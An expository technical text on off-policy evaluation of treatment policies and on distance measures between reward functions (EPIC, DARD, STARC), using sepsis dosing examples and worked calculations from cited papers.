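effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals the number of matching records when they all have the same weight. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because one patient's record makes up about half of the total weight.

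The second row of the table shows that an estimate can be right on average without being useful to any one hospital. If many hospitals each had 10,000 records, about 97% of them would have no matching survivor and would estimate a survival rate of zero. Most of the others would have one matching survivor and would estimate about 2,600%. The average over all the hospitals would be the correct 80%. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves a general version of this result. As trajectories get longer, the weighted return of a record tends to zero, while increasingly rare and large weights keep the average right.

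### Weighting each reward separately

A dose at hour 40 can't affect a reward at hour 8. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. With w_t for the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t, one record contributes

w₀r₀ + γw₁r₁ + γ²w₂r₂ + …

Early rewards then don't get the largest weights. But if the only reward comes at death or discharge, it is still weighted by the full product, so the estimate stays the same.

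Even with rewards at every step, per-decision weighting can make the estimate vary more than ordinary importance sampling does. Suppose clinicians choose dose A or B with equal probability at each of two steps, and the target policy always chooses A. Choosing A earns +1 at the first step and −1 at the second, so the target policy's return is 0. Ordinary importance sampling gives exactly 0 for every record, because a record with two As has a return of 0 and any other record has a weight of 0. Per-decision weighting gives 2 × 1 − 4 × 1 = −2 for two As, +2 for A followed by B, and 0 for the rest. These estimates average to 0 but vary from record to record.

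Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed similar cases with rewards between 0 and 1. In one two-step case, the ordinary estimate has a variance of 0.12 and the per-decision estimate has a variance of about 0.24, because errors at different steps may cancel under one weighting scheme and add up under another. They also prove that per-decision weighting does no worse than ordinary importance sampling if large weights tend to go with large weighted rewards, which they expect when the target policy is close to optimal.

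Over long horizons, the variance of per-decision weighting can still grow exponentially. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that this doesn't happen if no action's ratio exceeds 1/γ. With Tan and colleagues' discount factor γ of 0.99, meeting this condition would require that the target policy never be more than about 1% more likely than clinicians to choose a given dose. Rewards that shrink quickly over time also prevent exponential growth, but the reward for survival arrives at the end.

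### Predicting the return instead

Direct methods predict the return from the steps where patients received the target policy's dose, including steps in records that importance sampling discards. If a patient received the target policy's doses for nine steps and a different one on the tenth, importance sampling discards the whole record, even though the nine steps contain information about what the doses do. In the 10-step example, only about 10 of the 10,000 records match the target policy at every step, but patients received its dose in half of the 100,000 recorded steps.

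Most of them estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return if a patient in state s receives dose a now and the target policy chooses every later dose. Fitted Q evaluation starts from a rough guess, such as zero everywhere. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s', the evaluator computes

y = r + γ × (average of Q(s', a') over the doses a' that π would choose)

and fits a regression that predicts y from s and a. The fitted regression becomes the new Q, and the evaluator repeats the procedure until the predictions settle. Starting from zero, the first round predicts one step ahead, the second predicts two, and so on. The final estimate is the average Q over the patients' first states, with the target policy choosing the first dose.

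Another direct method uses the records to learn how patients' states change after each dose, then runs the target policy on simulated patients. As the previous section explained, such simulations are less reliable where records are scarce.

Neither method needs the clinicians' probabilities, but the state has to contain everything about the patient's past that affects the future, and the regression or model has to be able to represent the truth. Kallus and Uehara (2019) note in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that if the estimated Q doesn't approach the true one as records accumulate, the final estimate doesn't approach the true value either. This failure is also harder to notice than a failure of importance sampling. With importance sampling, the evaluator can see from an effective sample size near zero that few records are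 relevant, whereas a regression produces a precise-looking number even for doses that no clinician ever gave.

Sometimes it is enough to rank policies. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) do this for tasks that end in success or failure, such as a robot picking up an object. They score policies that choose the action with the highest Q-value by checking whether Q gives higher values to actions from successful runs than to actions in general. This requires neither importance weights nor a model of the environment, and the scores predicted which policies would do better on a real robot. But a hospital couldn't use these scores to estimate how many patients would survive under a policy.

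### Correcting the prediction with weighted errors

Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction from Q and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single dose, each record contributes

predicted outcome under π + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of the recorded dose)

Suppose the target policy always gives the high dose, clinicians give it to half of patients, and 80% of those who receive it survive. The evaluator's regression predicts 70%, so survival among these patients is 10 points higher than predicted. They make up half of the records and each has a weight of 2, so the correction averages 10 points across all records and the estimate is 80%.

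If the evaluator also wrongly believes that clinicians give the high dose 40% of the time, the weight becomes 2.5, the correction 12.5 points and the estimate 82.5%. Ordinary importance sampling with the same mistake would give 100%. If the prediction were right, its errors would average zero and a wrong weight would not bias the estimate. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right.

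Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies this to sequences of decisions. With V(s) for the average of Q(s, a) over the target policy's doses, one record contributes

V(s₀) + w₀[r₀ + γV(s₁) − Q(s₀, a₀)] + γw₁[r₁ + γV(s₂) − Q(s₁, a₁)] + …

Each bracket measures how much better a step went than the regression predicted. The weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole returns, so good predictions greatly reduce the variance. But each weight is still a product over all the earlier steps, so if the predictions are poor and the stay is long, the estimate has much the same variance problem as ordinary importance sampling.

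### Weighting states instead of histories

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, replace the product of ratios with a comparison of how often each policy leads to each state. If patients would be in a certain state twice as often under the target policy as under clinicians' practice, every recorded step from that state gets a weight of 2, however the patient got there. The evaluator multiplies this by the ratio for the current dose only:

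weight of a step = [d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] × [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

Here d_π(s) and d_μ(s) are the frequencies of state s under the two policies. This is marginalised importance sampling.

Liu, Tang and colleagues give an example with states arranged in a circle, where the behaviour policy usually moves clockwise and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.8, a recorded anticlockwise move has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so 20 such moves in a row have an ordinary weight of about a trillion. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the first factor, the ratio of their visit frequencies, is 1 and no step has a weight above 4.

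In a hospital, the first factor won't be 1, because a new dosing policy is meant to put patients in better states. The evaluator has to estimate d_π without running the policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues do this with a balance condition. If the weights are right, the reweighted steps that lead into a state must add up to that state's own weighted frequency, apart from an adjustment for where patients start when later rewards are discounted. They search for weights that satisfy this condition, using a second function to find where it fails.

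Marginalised weighting doesn't always reduce variance in short problems. In another of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's two-step cases, the variance is 0.23 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.27 for per-decision weighting and 0.32 for marginalised weighting, even though the evaluator knows the exact state frequencies. The advantage of marginalised weighting appears over longer horizons. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that its variance grows no faster than the square of the number of steps if the ratios stay bounded and the state frequencies behave smoothly.

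### The curse of horizon

Liu, Tang and colleagues call the exponential growth in variance the curse of horizon. To see whether it was just a fault of particular estimators, Kallus and Uehara calculated the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator could achieve with many records. They compared processes in which what happens next may depend on the patient's whole history with Markov processes, in which it depends only on the current state and action.

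When the whole history matters, the smallest possible variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, provided that the two policies keep differing and outcomes keep varying. No estimator can avoid this without a further assumption about the process. In a Markov process, the smallest possible variance is at most

C′ × R² × (number of steps)²

where R is the largest possible reward at one step and C′ is the largest ratio between the frequencies of any state and action under the two policies. If C′ stays the same, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies this limit by four. In the example with 50% agreement, the same change multiplies the weight of a matching record by 1,024.

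Kallus and Uehara also give a doubly robust estimator with marginalised weights that reaches the smallest possible variance. It fits Q and the weights on one part of the data and computes the estimate on another. Both fitted functions can be fairly rough because their errors multiply. If each is off by a tenth, the resulting error is on the order of a hundredth.

In practice, a patient's recorded state may not be Markov. Evaluators can always make it Markov by including the entire history, but Kallus and Uehara show that this doesn't help. The frequency ratio for a complete history is the product of the step ratios, so the exponential growth returns. A hospital therefore has to choose a description detailed enough to include what matters but short enough that many patients are still alike. The 48 variables in Tan and colleagues' records are one compromise, and the theory doesn't establish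 whether they are enough.

The requirements are stricter for tasks without an end. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), Kallus and Uehara show that if the process changes over time, evaluators can in general get reliable estimates only when the target policy is close enough to the behaviour policy. If the process is Markov and doesn't change over time, they can evaluate a very different policy, even from a single long trajectory. That may work for a chemical plant that runs for years, but sepsis records are much shorter, with at most 18 steps each.

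### High-confidence lower bounds

A hospital deciding whether to try a policy needs to know how bad the policy might be, as well as the best estimate of its value. A 95% lower bound is a number calculated so that it exceeds the true value at most 5% of the time.

Standard formulas for such bounds depend on the largest possible weighted return, which may be enormous. Thomas and colleagues show this in a simplified version of mountain car, a benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and each run lasts at most 20 steps. In 100,000 recorded runs, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard formulas, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless because returns can't be negative.

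Their solution is to cap every weighted return at some value c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped average is also a lower bound for the true one. With one cap for all records, the bound is

average − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n)

where the average and variance are those of the capped returns and δ is the permitted error rate, here 0.05. A low cap throws away real returns, and a high cap makes the second term large. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the records to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In mountain car, the bound was 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191.

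The bounds are weaker in the dosing examples. With 10 steps, 50% agreement and 10,000 records, about 8 patients match the policy and survive, and the formula gives a bound below zero for every cap. With 20 steps and 80% agreement, the bound is about 50%. A policy under which 80% of patients survive would therefore get a guarantee of only 50%, and a hospital where clinicians already save 75% would have no grounds to try it.

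Evaluators can get tighter bounds by giving up the strict guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) describes one way to do this, called bootstrapping. The evaluator randomly draws a new set of records from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After 2,000 repetitions, the spread of these averages shows roughly how uncertain the original average is. In a test on artificial data with a long tail, like that of weighted returns, both bounds were allowed an error rate of 5%. The strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap bound was wrong about 5% of the time.

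Jiang and Li likewise find strict intervals usually too pessimistic for practical use. But an approximate bound, such as one from the bootstrap, can mislead when few records match the policy. If only one record matches and that patient survived, the weighted estimate is 100% in every redrawn set that contains the record, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

Testing many policies on the same records also weakens the guarantee. If an evaluator tests twelve policies and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad one, the chance of at least one mistake may be as high as 60%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate and tests it once on the rest. An evaluator could instead hold each of the twelve tests to an error rate of 5%/12, but this raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 6.2 and lowers every bound. Both methods still assume that future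 patients will resemble past ones.

In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) use lower bounds to decide whether to deploy a new policy. In each round, they collect 300 runs from the existing policy, train a new policy on 20 of them and use the other 280 to calculate a 95% bootstrap lower bound on the new policy's average return. They deploy the new policy only if this bound is higher than the existing policy's average return. Otherwise they collect more runs and train further. They use fresh test data in every round so that earlier tests don't influence later ones.

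Radi and colleagues tried this on a shortened mountain car task with three estimators. Two of their training methods improved on the existing policy. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, but a learned model and a weighted doubly robust estimator did, in one case by the fourth round. They conclude that evaluators should prefer estimators that depend less on the behaviour policy. That is reasonable for mountain car, where simple equations govern the motion and a model is easy to learn. It is less reassuring for sepsis, where importance sampling is attractive because nobody has a good model of the patient.

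Bounds on the policy's value can also come from the Q-function. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) uses as bounds the highest and lowest policy values given by any Q-function in a chosen class that is consistent with the records. This avoids the products of weights, but the interval is wide when many different Q-functions fit. The guarantee also requires the true Q-function to be in the chosen class, which evaluators generally can't confirm from the records.

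### Where it works: random actions at Pinterest

Pinterest, a website where people save images and links called Pins, evaluates policies using records of real users. It orders Pins by a score that combines predictions of how a user will respond to each one. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies that adjust two of the weights in this score for each request. Each weight has seven possible values, so a policy chooses among 49 actions.

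To produce suitable records, Pinterest chooses one of the 49 actions at random for up to 1.25% of requests. Every action has a known probability of 1/49, so the researchers don't need to estimate the behaviour policy. The evaluation also treats each request as a single decision, so the weights don't multiply across a sequence of decisions. The random action matches the one a given policy would choose in about 1 of these requests in 49, and every match has the same weight. The researchers use seven days of records that they kept out of training, and the estimate is the average outcome of the matching requests.

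Zhou and colleagues then tested three policies on live traffic for two weeks. The table compares the predicted and actual changes in saves and in views of Pins shown alongside a related Pin, relative to Pinterest's existing settings.

| Policy | Saves, predicted | Saves, actual | Related views, predicted | Related views, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
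| Balanced | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| Favours related views | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Estimates from the records ranked the three policies correctly on both measures. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986, but these are weak evidence with only three policies. The estimated sizes of the changes were less accurate. For the last policy, the predicted gain in related views was about four times the actual gain.

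A second experiment set the balance separately for different groups of users. For the least active group, the estimates from existing records were that all three policies would increase saves, by 4.87%, 3.12% and 0.70%. The actual changes were +1.70%, −1.42% and −2.44%. The ranking was right again and the correlation was 0.929, but two of the three policies did worse than the existing settings. Pinterest can accept such errors because it tests promising policies on a small share of users before adopting one. A hospital considering a first trial needs to know whether the policy is better than usual care, which is the kind of comparison these estimates got wrong.

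A hospital also can't collect records by choosing doses at random. Giving patients in septic shock a random one of Tan and colleagues' 25 dose combinations would mean withholding vasopressors from some who need them and giving the maximum to others who don't. A bad ranking of Pins, by contrast, loses Pinterest a few clicks, and the company sees the result almost at once. Even with random doses, practically no patient would match a given policy throughout a long stay, because there are about 10²⁵ possible sequences of doses over 18 steps.

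Hospitals can randomise in a more limited way, between two treatments that doctors consider acceptable, as in clinical trials. If clinicians randomised one decision per stay between two acceptable doses, about 5,000 of 10,000 patients would match a target policy that differed from usual care only at that decision, and each would have a weight of 2. If they randomised ten such decisions, about 10 patients would match a policy that fixed all ten. Randomisation can therefore help evaluate a small change to usual care, but evaluating a policy that sets every dose would require further assumptions.

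## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

To compare a dozen candidate rewards by off-policy evaluation, a hospital has to train a policy on each, and few of its records may match what any of those policies would do. A reward distance can be computed without training any policies. The evaluator takes a set of transitions (single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state), scores each one with both reward functions, and calculates how much the scores differ. If one of the functions is the true reward or a good approximation of it, the distance measures how wrong the other is.

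### The case for skipping the policy

Nobody receives a dose during such a comparison. It also involves no training, so a large distance can't be caused by a failure of the training algorithm, as a bad run can. The calculation can be fast. In one simple simulated task, Gleave and colleagues computed a rough version in 17 seconds.

An evaluator can also score transitions that nobody has recorded. If no clinician gave a certain dose, off-policy evaluation has no outcomes for it, but a reward distance doesn't use outcomes. The evaluator can invent a transition in which a stable patient receives the highest dose of vasopressor and goes into shock, and check whether both rewards give it a low score. The evaluator can therefore check dangerous situations, which evaluators avoid in trials and which seldom appear in records.

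A distance can also reveal faults that running a policy would not. The two grid rewards, Path and Cliff, lead to the same route on a dry floor but are 0.27 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

### EPIC: removing the shaping, then the scale

Equivalent reward functions can give different raw scores because of shaping or changes of scale, so comparing raw scores does not work. Correlating the returns from long runs avoids this problem if every run starts in the same state, because shaping then shifts every return by about the same amount, −Φ(s₀). But patients arrive in different conditions, so their returns shift by different amounts. When Gleave and colleagues compared returns for two equivalent rewards in a task with varying starts, they got a distance of 0.56 instead of 0.

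Their own measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes the shaping from each transition first. The evaluator replaces each reward R with its canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')]

Here E means an average, A is a random action, and S and S' are random states drawn independently from the same distribution. The evaluator starts with the transition's own score, adds γ times the average score for steps from s', subtracts the average score for steps from s, and subtracts γ times the average score for all steps.

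Shaping lowers the score of every step out of s by Φ(s). It lowers their average score by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the effect. The bonus γΦ(s') for arriving in s' cancels in the same way against the average for steps out of s'. The remaining terms contain only the average of Φ over all states, and they cancel because S and S' have the same distribution.

A small example has two states, 0 and 1, and one action. The discount γ is 0.5, the averages weight both states equally, and the reward is 1 for arriving in state 1 and 0 otherwise. The shaping potential is Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2.

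| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of the original | Canonical form of the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, steps out of state 0 average 1, steps out of state 1 average −1, and all steps together average 0. The canonical score for moving from 0 to 1 is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Under the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, so the canonical score for the same move is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

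EPIC's other step removes the scale. The evaluator computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a set of transitions, called the coverage data, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so it doesn't change D. In the example, the canonical forms are identical, so ρ is 1 and D is 0. Without the canonical step, the correlation would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38, although the two rewards are equivalent. Unrelated rewards, which have a correlation of 0, are about 0.71 apart, and exactly opposite ones are 1 apart. Small distances require very high correlations, such as 0.98 for a distance of 0.1.

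### A guarantee that needs a tiny distance

Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one. Someone who follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A has a regret of at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage data. K is the coverage constant. It has to be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the coverage data. If one of the policies makes a transition that the data lack, no K is large enough and the bound disappears. Off-policy evaluation fails for a similar reason when clinicians never gave a dose, but here the evaluator can add the missing transition by making it up.

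The bound applies even to environments where nobody has run a policy, as long as K covers the transitions that happen there, but it is very loose. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 100 states, and so 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage data contain all of them equally often, K may have to be as large as 40,000, because a policy that always makes one particular transition makes it 40,000 times as often as it appears in the data.

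The bound is then 640,000 × ‖R_A‖₂ × D / (1 − γ). Suppose the true reward is always +1 or −1, so ‖R_A‖₂ is 1. Returns then lie between −1/(1 − γ) and +1/(1 − γ), so no policy's regret can exceed 2/(1 − γ), whatever the learned reward. The bound improves on this only if 640,000 × D is less than 2, so D must be below about 0.000003. That requires a correlation within about 2 parts in 100 billion of 1.

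Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage data to reduce K. In the grid, each move from each square leads to only one place, so at most 400 transitions are possible. With K at 400, the distance must be below about 0.0003. Even with K at 1, its lowest possible value, the distance must be below 0.125.

The best learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments had a distance of about 0.03 and produced a policy almost as good as the true reward did. Even the true reward had a measured distance of about 0.00005 from itself because of sampling error, which is more than ten times the limit for the grid with uniform coverage. The comparison is rough, because the maze has continuous states and needs a different version of the bound. But it suggests that the guarantee will rarely apply, so evaluators who use EPIC have to rely on how well it has predicted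 policy quality in experiments.

### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

The main experiments use PointMaze, the simulated maze in which a point has to get round a wall. Gleave and colleagues computed each reward's distance from the true reward on three sets of coverage data, taken from a policy that moves at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The table shows these distances multiplied by 1,000.

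| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Fitted to samples of the true reward | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Fitted to preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order on every set of data. The two with small distances are also the two that produced good new policies, even with the wall moved. This is a success for EPIC. The usual check would also have passed the adversarial rewards, but the distances show that these rewards are faulty, and nobody has to train a new policy to find out.

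Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward, which has a false peak on the far side of the wall, to make this kind of measurement fail. A point that moves at random rarely reaches the false peak, and an expert has no reason to go there. Mirage therefore looks better than any of the learned rewards on random data and as good as the true reward on expert data. Yet it produces a poor policy, with a return of −30.4 compared with −5.19 for the true reward.

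Mirage's errors show up on the mixture because the expert's moves take the point round the wall and the random moves then take it off the direct path. Mirage's distance there is 0.397, similar to that of the better adversarial reward. Gleave and colleagues conclude that coverage data should include a broad range of plausible transitions.

Hospital records are closer to the expert data. Clinicians steer patients away from bad states, so a reward function with a false peak in one of those states could pass a comparison on their records. An evaluator could add invented transitions, but would have to guess where the peak might be. A training algorithm searches for high scores, so it may find the peak without a guess. One compromise would be to train a policy on a simulated patient and add its transitions to the coverage data, without using the policy for treatment advice. The simulator would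 only be needed to find transitions to check, which is easier than predicting how many patients survive.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form averages over pairs of states drawn independently, and most such pairs can't occur one after the other. In the ten-by-ten grid, at least 99% of the 40,000 combinations are impossible. In the sepsis records, a pair might show a patient who is dying and then, four hours later, ready for discharge.

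Gleave and colleagues deliberately included such transitions because what is impossible in training may be possible elsewhere. This works for a hand-written reward, since its formula gives sensible scores everywhere. But a learned reward is reliable only on transitions like those in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain anything similar, so the learned score is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC's averages include many such scores.

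Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The canonical form becomes

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')]

where S' is now a state that the model predicts after s, and S'' is one that it predicts after s'. Shaping still cancels, and the evaluator then computes the Pearson distance as before. The last average still pairs states that may not follow each other, because S'' comes after s' and not after S'. But both are close to the original transition, so the learned scores are more likely to be reasonable.

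Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in Reacher, in which a simulated robot arm moves its tip to a target. They trained a new policy on each reward and measured the policy's true return. The distances in the table are again multiplied by 1,000 and were calculated from random movements.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Policy's average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
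| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression on randomly paired states | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Regression on real transitions | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the reward with added noise far from the true reward, even though the two are equivalent on everything the arm can do and the noisy reward's policy did just as well. The two regression rewards also suggest that the problem comes from the state pairs EPIC uses. They led to similar policies, but the one trained on that kind of state pair has a much smaller EPIC distance.

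EPIC also puts the preference-trained reward closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward (165 against 182), although its policy earned a return of only 33, against 82. The wrong order may be due to chance, since the standard errors over five repetitions are about 4 and 11. But a measure that can't separate two rewards with such different returns isn't much use for choosing between them. DARD puts the two in the right order, with a gap several times its standard error.

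DARD's numbers are harder to interpret than its rankings. Between the two regression rewards, the distance rose from 31 to 50 without the policy getting any worse, but a further rise to 64 came with a 60% fall in return. In Wulfe and colleagues' other task, where an agent steers between bouncing balls, a preference-trained reward had a distance of 110, but its policy earned only 10% less than the regression reward's policy. No single cut-off would therefore separate acceptable rewards from unacceptable ones in both tasks.

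Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD works badly where every possible next step earns nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then outweigh the real differences. PointMaze is such a task, since the point moves only a tiny distance at each step. On random data from PointMaze, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made the time steps five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

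The result also depends on the transition model. In Reacher, a learned model gave nearly the same distances as the exact simulator on random data, but on expert data it made the learned rewards look closer to the true reward than they were. A transition model trained on ordinary traffic might never predict a collision, so two rewards that disagree only about collisions could look equivalent unless the coverage data contain collisions. DARD also assumes that actions will keep having the same effects, so it gives up EPIC's protection against a change of environment.

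In medicine, DARD needs predictions only one or two steps ahead, so errors don't build up over a whole hospital stay as they can in a full simulation. But the predictions have to cover every action, including doses that clinicians avoid, and the records contain the least information about those. Wulfe and colleagues warn that designers might use the distance in place of other checks and so deploy an unsafe system.

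### STARC and bounds in both directions

EPIC has no proof that a large distance implies high worst-case regret, and DARD came with no bound on regret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, describes a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Calculating such a distance takes three steps.

The evaluator first puts each reward into a canonical form. One version uses the expected return V(s) from each state under some fixed policy, which can be any policy:

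C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

The average is over the next states S' that can follow action a in state s. This average equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the Q-function from off-policy evaluation. It is how much the expected return changes if a patient receives dose a now and the fixed policy chooses every other dose. Subtracting V(s) removes shaping. Averaging over next states also removes differences that cancel across outcomes, such as the difference between a reward of 0 and a reward that is equally likely to be +10 or −10. EPIC and DARD don't remove these differences.

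Next, the evaluator divides each canonical form by a measure of its size, so that scale no longer matters. Finally, the evaluator calculates an ordinary distance between the two results, such as the square root of the summed squared differences.

To see what the bounds mean, suppose that a hospital replaces its usual treatment policy with a new one because the learned reward ranks the new one at least as high. The true return that the hospital loses is at most

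U × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen version of the distance. If the best policy saves 80 patients in 100, the worst saves 30, and U times the distance is 0.1, then the change costs at most 5 lives per 100 patients. Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only the best policy for each reward, which training seldom finds. The bound by Skalse and colleagues covers any replacement that the learned reward favours. It also measures the loss against what was at stake. EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward scores, which may be enormous even if the best and worst policies differ by very little, and a bound larger than that difference is useless.

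Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some other constant L, there is always a pair of policies for which following the learned reward's preference loses at least

L × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × distance

So a large distance means that at least one bad replacement would score as an improvement under the learned reward. That replacement may be one that nobody would consider, since the proof allows all pairs of policies, including absurd ones. The theorems establish that the constants U and L exist, but a hospital would also need to know how large U is before it could convert a measured distance into a number of lives.

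The two-state example shows why EPIC has no lower bound. The example allows only one action, and therefore only one policy, so no reward can lead to a worse choice. Yet the EPIC distance between a reward for arriving in state 0 and a reward for arriving in state 1 is 1, the maximum. With the STARC formula, the distance is 0, because the only available action is also what the fixed policy does, which makes both canonical forms zero. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can provide a lower bound for all environments at once. Skalse and colleagues get a lower bound by calculating the distance for one environment, so a second hospital whose patients respond differently would need a new calculation.

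Skalse and colleagues also criticise the theory behind the older measures. They say some of the proofs break because Gleave and colleagues allow evaluators to use one distribution of transitions for the canonical form and another for the correlation. An evaluator who drops impossible transitions from the coverage data but keeps them in the canonical averages is using two distributions in this way. The DARD distance can still depend on impossible transitions through its last average. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the action, and two rewards differ only on transitions that never happen. All policies are equally good under each reward, but the DARD distance is above zero.

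To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The improvement over EPIC and DARD is clear but moderate, and the environments were small enough for exact calculation.

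Larger tasks require estimates, and Skalse and colleagues got poor ones in the one continuous task they tried, a version of Reacher. Using a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2, they got 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct distance is 0. For an exactly opposite reward, they got 1.71 instead of 2. They think noise inflates the estimates, and note that the rewards were still in the expected order. That order is enough for choosing among candidates but not for the regret bound, which depends on the size of the distance. In their Reacher tests, Wulfe and colleagues got 0.00 for a shaped copy with both EPIC and DARD.

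### Missing transitions and recent uses

Recent criticism of these distances concerns the data they need. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers rewards known only for the transitions in a sample. The usual approximation of EPIC adds up the known rewards and divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing. If many are missing, the averages are wrong and the shaping doesn't cancel.

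Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this in an example with eight states and one action. Every transition has a true reward of 1, to which they add random shaping. The canonical score should be the same whatever the shaping, and with complete data it was. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing, which is several times the true reward. DARD's scores varied less because it uses fewer states, but Nyanhongo and colleagues consider it sensitive to which nearby transitions are in the sample.

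The problem doesn't affect every comparison, because a learned reward is usually a program that can score any transition, although the scores may be unreliable. But if the reference is a set of doctors' ratings, most transitions will have no rating. Filling in the missing ratings with a fitted model makes the reference a learned reward too, and its scores may also be unreliable far from its data.

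Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance whose canonical form has eight terms instead of four. It averages over the sampled transitions and uses the extra terms to cancel leftover shaping. They tested it in seven settings, including strategy games and MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Their distance was better than EPIC or DARD at identifying which agent a learned reward came from, giving smaller distances between rewards learned from the same agent and larger ones between rewards from different agents. This is useful for studying how agents differ, but two rewards learned from the same clinicians could be close and share a dangerous mistake.

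They also object that STARC distances require value functions, which must be computed iteratively and may take about as much computation as training a policy. Skalse and colleagues, however, describe their distances as needing little computation. The value function can be that of any fixed policy, so a hospital could use its clinicians' policy. It could then estimate the value function from the returns in its records without importance weights, because that policy produced the records. The canonical form would still require the likely next states for every dose, including doses the clinicians never gave.

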